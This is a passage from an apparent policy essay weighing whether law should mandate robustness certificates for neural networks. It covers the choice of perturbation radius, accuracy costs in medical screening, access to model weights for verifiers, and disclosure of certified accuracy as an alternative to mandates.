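The main danger of a law that requires a certificate without fixing the perturbation set is that companies would choose the easiest specification, so the law would require almost nothing. An ordinary ReLU network's scores change continuously with its input, so every image it classifies correctly, without a tie for first place, has some ball around it in which the label can't change. As the required radius approaches zero, the network's true robust accuracy therefore approaches its ordinary test accuracy, even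 if PGD defeats it completely at larger radii.

Fixing the radius in law would prevent this, but the chosen radius might still have little to do with real hazards. Ghalan and colleagues complain that researchers choose the radius of a norm ball to keep the computation tractable. A regulator who consulted today's tool developers could choose the same small radii, and companies would then work on robustness to faint speckle instead of fog, stickers or new scanners.

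A requirement could also cause deaths if it forced developers to use less accurate networks. Training traffic-sign classifiers for patch certificates and adding the defence lowered their accuracy on unaltered signs by 5.5 percentage points. If a retinal network's sensitivity fell by the same amount, a programme that screened 10,000 people, 1,000 of them with the disease, would miss 55 more cases. Regulators would need to weigh those missed cases against an attack that has been shown only in laboratories. A rare failure in a network that controls an aircraft near other traffic could kill hundreds of people at once, so a small loss of average performance might be worth accepting there.

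Getting access to the network is also a practical obstacle. Outsiders can test a car or a scanner without seeing inside it, but Ghalan and colleagues note that their verifier needs the network's weights and design. A company might refuse to give these to a public body, but it could let an accredited laboratory run the verifier under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the network it checked is the one in the product. Verifiers can have bugs, which is another reason to ask for proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

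The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where the inputs are few and have physical meanings. A regulator could require proof that a controller given exact distances obeys the cut-in rule, or that a braking-distance estimator is monotonic, and engineers could judge whether the specification made sense. Verifiers can already handle many networks of this size.

Requiring developers of camera and scanner networks to disclose robustness results would do less harm than requiring them to pass a robustness test. The regulator could base the perturbation set on measurements of real sensors and on plausible attacks, and the developer would report accuracy under attack and certified accuracy over that set. A useful cancer detector with a certified accuracy of 0% could still be sold, but the hospital would know that nobody has ruled out a worst-case failure. It could then decide how carefully to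 protect its image files and when to ask for a second reading.
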